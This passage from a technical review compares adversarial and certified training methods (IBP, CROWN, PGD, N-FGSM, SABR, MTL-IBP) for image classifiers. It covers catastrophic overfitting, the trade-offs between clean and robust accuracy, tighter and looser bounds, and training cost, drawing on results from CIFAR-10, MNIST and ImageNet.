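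Narrow intervals plausibly help by keeping the network close to linear. If a unit's interval doesn't include zero, its ReLU is either on or off throughout the box, so the unit is linear there. FGSM is then less likely to overshoot a peak in the loss. Results from De Palma and colleagues fit this explanation. On CNN-7 at 24/255, the IBP loss was about 3.3 million after N-FGSM training, 210,000 after PGD-5 and 26,000 after PGD-10. This is only a correlation, and narrow intervals also make the outputs less sensitive to any change in the input. Tracking gradient alignment with and without the penalty would help separate the two effects.

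De Palma and colleagues conclude that the effect of ForwAbs doesn't come merely from a small ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. When they trained with N-FGSM and a strong ℓ1 penalty, the IBP loss did not fall nearly as much as it did with ForwAbs.

Networks with the same ℓ1 norm can widen an interval by different amounts. In a chain of two weights, 4 and 1 widen it fourfold, while 2.5 and 2.5 widen it 6.25-fold, although both pairs have an ℓ1 norm of 5. ForwAbs penalises the product of the weights, which determines the width, whereas ℓ1 penalises their sum. Batch normalisation may further weaken the effect of the ℓ1 penalty, because it can undo a uniform reduction in the weights.

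However, the ℓ1 test measured the IBP loss at 8/255, not whether ℓ1 prevents catastrophic overfitting. The only reported coefficient is 0.04, because larger values caused numerical problems or produced a constant classifier. The result shows that ℓ1 is a poor way to narrow intervals, but not whether a different weight penalty could prevent catastrophic overfitting without narrowing them.

The bound itself seems to matter more for shallow networks at large radii. Training with IBP alone gave 16.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 and 16.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the training bound was close to the real worst case for most images. At 8/255, the best Exp-IBP network had an IBP loss of about 49,000, whereas a constant classifier would have a loss of 2.3. The bound therefore guaranteed nothing, but the network was still nine points more robust than the one trained with IBP alone.

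*Expressive Losses* also found that a mixed loss can work well without closely matching the worst case. On CIFAR-10 validation images, the best combination of clean and verified loss came from training losses above the estimated worst case at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. This result is for certified training, but it also suggests that α is a regularisation setting to tune and that no particular value makes the mixture equal the true worst-case loss.

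### Work since 2025

Two later studies improve the mixed losses or their tuning, but both focus on certified accuracy and do not retest catastrophic overfitting. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran an automated search over learning rates, warm-up and ramp-up lengths, attack settings and each method's coefficients. They kept every configuration unless the search found another with both higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy.

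Many published settings were poorly tuned, and recent methods improved on older ones by less than originally reported, especially at larger radii. SABR was generally better when clean accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did. Kaulen and colleagues also found that the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy depends on complex interactions between several settings. This is a reason for caution about the experiments above, which mostly tuned one coefficient with everything else fixed.

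*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The student trains on a mixed loss and learns to match the teacher's internal features. Since those features should match throughout the box, the method blends the student's features under attack with their IBP limits, using the same α as in the main loss. Suppose the teacher's value for one feature is 1, the student's value under attack is 0.8, and the student's IBP limits are 0.2 and 1.5. At α = 0.5, the blended limits are 0.5 and 1.15, and the penalty is the larger of their squared distances from 1, which is 0.25.

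Distillation from an adversarially trained teacher significantly improved the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, and the students had much higher certified accuracy than their teachers. De Palma still describes certified networks as less accurate on clean data and less robust to attacks than adversarially trained ones. The method also requires a robust teacher, so adversarial training must succeed first.

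## What stability costs in accuracy, robustness and compute

Networks trained on interval bounds are usually less accurate on clean images than networks trained against attacks, which are themselves less accurate than ordinary networks. Papers often put all of this down to one trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but there are at least three, and theory covers only part of each:

| Trade-off | Proved in some setting | Only observed |
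|---|---|---|
| Clean against robust accuracy in the finished network | For data where inputs with different labels lie within ε of each other | On image datasets, where the loss of accuracy also depends on the training method |
| Stable training against a strong training attack | The one-weight model's training signal weakens as ε grows | Deep networks stall or collapse at large ε |
| A tight bound against one that is easy to train on | Some tight bounds jump as the weights change, but IBP's never does | Training on these bounds usually gives lower certified accuracy |

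### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

The first trade-off can be unavoidable. Suppose, for example, that 60% of inputs are at x = 0 with label A, 10% are at x = 0.1 with label B, and 30% are at x = 1 with label B. A classifier predicts A below some threshold and B above it.

| ε | Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.09 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.12 | 0.09 | 100% | 30% |
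| 0.12 | 0.5 | 90% | 90% |

At ε = 0.08, the boxes around 0 and 0.1 overlap, so no classifier is robust on both inputs, but robustness does not have to reduce clean accuracy. At ε = 0.12, the box around 0 contains the input at 0.1, so any classifier that is robust at 0 must wrongly answer A at 0.1. Overlapping boxes limit robust accuracy, but clean accuracy has to fall only if a box contains an input with a different label.

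Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that this happens on CIFAR-10. They show a training picture of a bird whose 8/255 box contains images that look like deer. A network that classifies everything in the box as a bird will misclassify any such deer image at test time. The argument is plausible, but it rests on selected pictures, and clean accuracy falls only if deer images like these appear in the data.

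They also trained networks at every radius from 1/255 to 8/255. As the radius increased, clean accuracy fell and robustness rose, as is usual. Such a curve describes only one training method, and another method may do better on both measures.

### A separate radius for each image

Balaji and colleagues' method gives each training image its own ε. It stores a radius for every image and updates it as follows:

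1. Attack the image with PGD at a radius 1.9/255 larger than the stored one. If the network still answers correctly, take the larger radius as the candidate.
2. Otherwise, attack at the stored radius. If the network answers correctly, keep that radius as the candidate.
3. If both attacks succeed, take a radius 1.9/255 smaller than the stored one.
4. Set the new radius to 90% of the stored value plus 10% of the candidate.

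A stored radius of 8/255 becomes 8.19/255, 8/255 or 7.81/255. Training then uses a PGD attack at the new radius, but leaves images unaltered if the network misclassifies them without any attack.

A warm-up comes before this, with the same radius of 8/255 for every image. Balaji and colleagues tested the method with and without it on CIFAR-100. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy against 1,000-step PGD at 8/255:

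| Training method | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-32-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.88 / 0.01 | 79.91 / 0.00 |
| Plain PGD | 55.11 / 19.91 | 59.58 / 25.49 |
| Own radius, no warm-up | 68.34 / 13.30 | 75.48 / 13.71 |
| Own radius, with warm-up | 63.90 / 17.11 | 68.80 / 24.36 |

A warm-up of five epochs out of 200 lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 4.4 percentage points and raised its robust accuracy by 3.8 points. Both changes were larger on the WideResNet, where clean accuracy fell by 6.7 points and robust accuracy rose by 10.7 points.

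Progressive hardening starts with weak attacks because full-strength ones can leave the network stuck near its random starting weights. This warm-up does the opposite, holding ε at 8/255 to keep the attacks from becoming too weak. An untrained network fails at almost any radius, so the update rule would shrink the radius of nearly every image, including those that a trained network could easily defend. The warm-up delays these updates until the network has trained enough for its failures to indicate which images are hard to defend. Since a radius can change by only 0.19/255 per epoch, a poor start would also take a long time to undo.

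The warm-up works only if plain PGD training can make progress without help, as it does on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, so it would probably stall at any radius where plain training stalls. It may also be gentler than it sounds, because the published pseudocode also applies the exception for misclassified images during the warm-up.

P-SAT also lost robust accuracy in several settings while gaining clean accuracy, although its schedule ends with every image under full attack. When each image has its own radius, some images are never under full attack. The method gives small radii to the images that are easiest to attack, which are also the ones on which an 8/255 test attack is most likely to succeed. The attacks were not weak overall, since the average radius in one run rose to about 11/255.

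On ImageNet, the choice between the two methods depends on the test radius. A ResNet-50 reached 51.0% clean accuracy with plain training at 16/255 and 62.7% with separate radii. Against an attack that aims for a randomly chosen wrong class, separate radii raised accuracy from 50.9% to 61.5% at a test radius of 4/255 but lowered it from 35.8% to 22.7% at 16/255.

The WideResNet results on CIFAR-10 are the best evidence that plain PGD training can miss a better combination of clean accuracy and robustness. Giving each image its own radius raised accuracy against 1,000-step PGD from 44.8% to 46.5%, and clean accuracy from 86.9% to 90.7% or 91.3% (two tables in the paper give different figures). But accuracy against adversarial examples made on another network fell from 62.8% to 58.2%, and the tests did not include AutoAttack. CAT20, which also uses a separate radius for each image, did very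 badly under AutoAttack in the comparison by Sitawarin and colleagues.

These experiments vary the radius, but an attack also gets stronger when it takes more steps, because it searches the box better. A larger radius makes training more likely to stall, while extra steps help to prevent catastrophic overfitting but can lower clean accuracy. When De Palma and colleagues trained CNN-7 for 160 epochs at 24/255, going from five steps to ten raised AutoAttack accuracy from 11.5% to 15.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 49.3% to 40.0%.

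### Why tighter bounds can train worse

In certified training, the loose bounds from IBP often produce networks with higher certified accuracy than tighter bounds do, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst-case loss. To explain this, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) examined how each bound changes with the weights in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*.

They compared five relaxations, which are rules for enclosing the possible outputs of a ReLU in a simple shape. IBP and CROWN are two of them. DeepZ encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines. hBox uses IBP's limits for a ReLU that could be either on or off, but keeps the exact relation between units elsewhere. The fifth is the CROWN-IBP bound, used throughout training instead of shifting to IBP as usual.

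To measure tightness, they took an ordinary MNIST network, plotted the share of images that each relaxation could certify as ε increased, and computed the area under the curve. They then trained a small convolutional network with each relaxation and measured its certified accuracy at ε = 0.3:

| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Low | 86.8% |
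| hBox | 1.76 | No | Low | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP throughout | 2.15 | No | High | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | High | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | High | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues also proved that, with a perfect optimiser, a relaxation that is tighter on every bound can't do worse than a looser one. At the looser relaxation's best weights, the tighter one certifies every example that the looser one does, so its own best result is at least as good. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every bound, so its lower score must come from the optimisation.

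#### Continuity and sensitivity

A relaxation is continuous if its output bounds never jump when the weights change smoothly. Sensitivity measures how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. If the first layer's weights shift by an amount δ along the gradient and everything else stays fixed, each output bound is a ratio of two polynomials in δ. The sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can have.

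For IBP and hBox, the sensitivity is 1, so the bounds are piecewise linear. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the formulas give upper limits on sensitivity of 20,100 for CROWN-IBP and 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN. High sensitivity doesn't guarantee a rugged curve.

A network with a single ReLU shows both properties. Its output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, where the input x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is the only trainable parameter. For w between −1 and 1, the input to the ReLU ranges from w − 1 to w + 1, and the lowest possible output is 1.

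IBP gives exactly this value. DeepZ puts the line λ(x + w) under the ReLU, with λ = (w + 1)/2, so its lower bound is

(w + 1)(w − 1)/2 + 1 = (w² + 1)/2

If the interval reaches at least as far below zero as above it, CROWN uses the constant line 0, which gives a bound of 1. Otherwise it uses the line x + w, which gives a bound of w.

| w | True minimum | IBP | DeepZ | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
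| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

CROWN's bound drops from 1 to 0 as w passes zero. The bound is flat just below zero, so the gradient there doesn't reflect the coming drop. DeepZ's bound has no jump but is curved, and a deeper network multiplies such curves together. IBP is exact here because there is only one unit. The other relaxations gain their advantage in larger networks, where several units share the same inputs.

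#### How good the evidence is

Jovanović and colleagues repeated the comparison for six combinations of network and dataset, using four datasets in all. IBP came first in five. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, where training with CROWN-IBP throughout scored 41.1% and training with IBP scored 40.4%. The ranking also held when they varied the initialisation, learning rate and optimiser in a subset of the experiments.

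Comparing whole relaxations can't isolate one property, since they differ in several ways at once. A more direct experiment started from IBP and deliberately loosened it. One version widened every interval by ω at each end before each ReLU. The other versions added between 0 and ω in a sawtooth pattern, which made their bounds tighter than the first version's but gave them jumps. These are the average certified accuracies on MNIST over four seeds, in per cent:

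| Version | ω = 0.01 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jumps | 85.4 | 80.0 | 73.4 |
| Few jumps | 85.8 | 81.8 | 78.3 |
| 100 times as many | 86.1 | 79.9 | 68.0 |
| 1,000 times as many | 86.1 | 57.0 | 11.3 |

The tighter bound performed better when there were few jumps, but with many large jumps, training ended at 11.3% accuracy, the same as labeling every digit a 1. This is strong evidence that discontinuity can ruin training and that a network can tolerate some of it.

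The evidence for sensitivity is weaker because it comes mostly from the poor results of DeepZ and similar relaxations. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but improving one property often made another worse, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP. The paradox applies to training with one relaxation at a time, and standard CROWN-IBP avoids part of the problem by shifting to IBP during the ramp-up.

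### What interval bounds do to accuracy

IBP may be the easiest bound to train on, but it still restricts the network heavily. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, measured the cost by training one seven-layer architecture with many methods and tuning each of them. EDAC is a more recent form of adversarial training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack:

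| Training method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4 / ≈0 / 93.8 | 88.7 / ≈0 / 72.4 | 78.7 / ≈0 / 35.9 | 46.8 / ≈0 / 33.2 |
| EDAC | 99.5 / ≈0 / 95.0 | 89.2 / ≈0 / 72.4 | 79.0 / ≈0 / 42.5 | 46.8 / ≈0 / 33.2 |
| IBP | 98.5 / 93.8 / 94.3 | 67.5 / 56.0 / 56.1 | 48.5 / 35.3 / 35.5 | 26.8 / 19.8 / 19.8 |
| SABR | 98.7 / 93.7 / 94.5 | 77.9 / 63.6 / 65.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 / 36.1 | 30.6 / 21.0 / 21.2 |
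| MTL-IBP | 98.7 / 93.9 / 94.6 | 78.8 / 64.4 / 67.7 | 54.3 / 35.4 / 36.0 | 36.0 / 27.7 / 28.5 |

The first two rows use AutoAttack, and the others use PGD combined with an exhaustive search. Mao and colleagues consider the two attacks about equally strong. The near-zero certified accuracies mean that a verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The networks may well be robust on some of those images, but nobody can prove it without a lot of computation.

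Certified training is clearly the better choice when the user needs a guarantee. On MNIST at 0.3, it also comes close to adversarial training in everything else, and it beats PGD, but not EDAC, under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SABR and MTL-IBP beat PGD under attack by at most 0.2 points, while their clean accuracy is more than 24 points lower. Even this small advantage over PGD probably reflects the weak PGD baseline discussed in the previous section, and EDAC is over six points more robust than either method.

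The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is larger for networks without this architecture's limits. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.4%, while the large P-SAT network scored 50.8% under AutoAttack. Rice and colleagues used 500,000 extra training images to reach nearly 60% against PGD. The tuning and distillation studies of 2026 improved certified accuracy but did not close this gap.

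Newer certified methods help most at small radii. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 8.4 percentage points higher than IBP's. At 8/255 the gap was only 0.1 points, and MTL-IBP's main advantage was clean accuracy, which was 5.8 points higher.

#### Where the clean accuracy goes

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, an earlier paper by Mao, Vechev and two colleagues, measured how strongly IBP constrains the weights. Mao and colleagues summarise the measure as the width of the tightest possible box around the output divided by the width of the IBP box, after replacing the network with a linear one near the input. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact.

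In the earlier worked example with two hidden units, the output's true range was 0.4 wide and the IBP interval was 0.8 wide, so the tightness is 0.5. The interval was too wide because x₁ affects the output through two units whose effects cancel. For a linear network, IBP is exact only if no such cancellation occurs. Training for tight intervals therefore discourages combinations of units that partly cancel, even where they would help the network classify clean images.

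*CTBENCH* found that the methods with the highest certified accuracy at small ε constrained the weights least. This pattern did not hold at large ε. Loosening the constraint is therefore a good way to recover accuracy at ε = 2/255, but it can reduce certified accuracy at 8/255.

The constraint that interval bounds impose also has a benefit, since it may prevent catastrophic overfitting by keeping the network nearly linear. Mao and colleagues fed in 50 noisy copies of each image to estimate how many ReLU units switch between on and off within the box. On MNIST with a perturbation radius of 0.1, networks trained with IBP had about a third as many of these units as networks trained with EDAC, which supports this explanation.

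Some images are hard for every certified method tested. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, six methods all failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If their errors were independent, there would have been almost no overlap. Mao and colleagues suggest a curriculum based on image difficulty, which would bring progressive hardening into certified training, but they didn't test one.

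#### Large radii

Researchers disagree about whether certified training also reduces robustness to attacks. According to De Palma and colleagues, *How Robust Accuracy Suffers from Certified Training with Convex Relaxations* (De Bartolomeis and colleagues, 2023) mainly concludes that certified training produces less robustness than multi-step training. They add that the paper's appendix contains opposite results, although the schedules and optimisers differed between methods. Gowal and colleagues had found similar exceptions with shallow networks and long schedules.

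The radius matters a lot. IBP alone beat ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 in the 160-epoch runs by De Palma and colleagues. The clean accuracies from the same runs, in per cent, show what this cost:

| Training method | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 77.1 | 58.4 | 40.0 |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 74.3 | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 76.3 | 31.3 | 23.0 |
| IBP alone | 39.4 | 31.7 | 23.5 |

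At 8/255, Exp-IBP lowered clean accuracy by less than a point compared with PGD-10. At 16/255, it lowered clean accuracy by 27 points and did not improve AutoAttack accuracy. De Palma and colleagues chose its coefficient for robustness alone, so a different coefficient might reduce clean accuracy less.

At 8/255, *CTBENCH* reports 48.5% clean accuracy and 35.5% under attack for IBP on the same architecture, compared with 39.4% and 29.4% here. Part of IBP's apparent loss of accuracy at this radius therefore comes from settings and schedule.

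### What each method costs to train

Published training times come from different hardware, so it is safer to count pairs of forward and backward passes through the network. De Palma and colleagues trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 with both a 30-epoch and a 160-epoch schedule, which allows a fairly direct comparison:

| Training method | Pairs per update | Epochs | Pairs per image, whole run | AutoAttack accuracy |
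|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | up to 3 | 30 | up to 90 | 15.0% |
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | about 4 | 30 | about 120 | 14.5% |
| PGD-5 | 6 | 30 | 180 | 13.3% |
| IBP alone | about 2 | 160 | about 320 | 16.7% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 30 | 330 | 16.0% |
| PGD-5 | 6 | 160 | 960 | 11.5% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 160 | 1,760 | 15.1% |

Each IBP update takes little compute, but the training schedule is long, so a full run takes about as much compute as a short PGD-10 run. The two are also similarly robust, with IBP ahead by 0.7 points, compared with its 1.6-point lead over the long PGD-10 run. The strongest case for IBP as a defence against attacks is therefore less clear than it appears from the 160-epoch results.

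The extra epochs did not help PGD training here. Robust overfitting could be the reason, although the two schedules also used different optimisers.

The number of passes only roughly predicts training time. N-FGSM with Exp-IBP needed fewer passes than PGD-5 but took nearly as long per epoch. The methods ranked similarly in speed on all three architectures that De Palma and colleagues timed.

Other choices can change the total far more:

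- **Ramp-up.** The CIFAR-10 runs in *CTBENCH* last 160 epochs at 2/255 and 240 at 8/255, and about half of each run is ramp-up. The 3,200 epochs that Gowal and colleagues used would take at least 6,400 pairs per image.
- **The attack in a combined loss.** Mao and colleagues used eight attack steps from each of three random starts on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, or 24 pairs before the weight update. They note that a single-step attack gives similar results in certified training.
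- **A separate radius for each image.** Choosing the radius takes one or two extra PGD attacks. With ten steps per attack, an update needs 21 or 31 pairs instead of 11.
- **Tighter relaxations.** CROWN ran out of memory on the four-layer CIFAR-10 network that Jovanović and colleagues used.

Certification requires more computation after training. It takes very little when IBP's own bounds are enough, but measuring the full certified accuracy of networks trained with a combined loss often requires a slower verifier. *CTBENCH* allows up to 1,000 seconds per image, so checking 10,000 test images one at a time could take up to 116 days.
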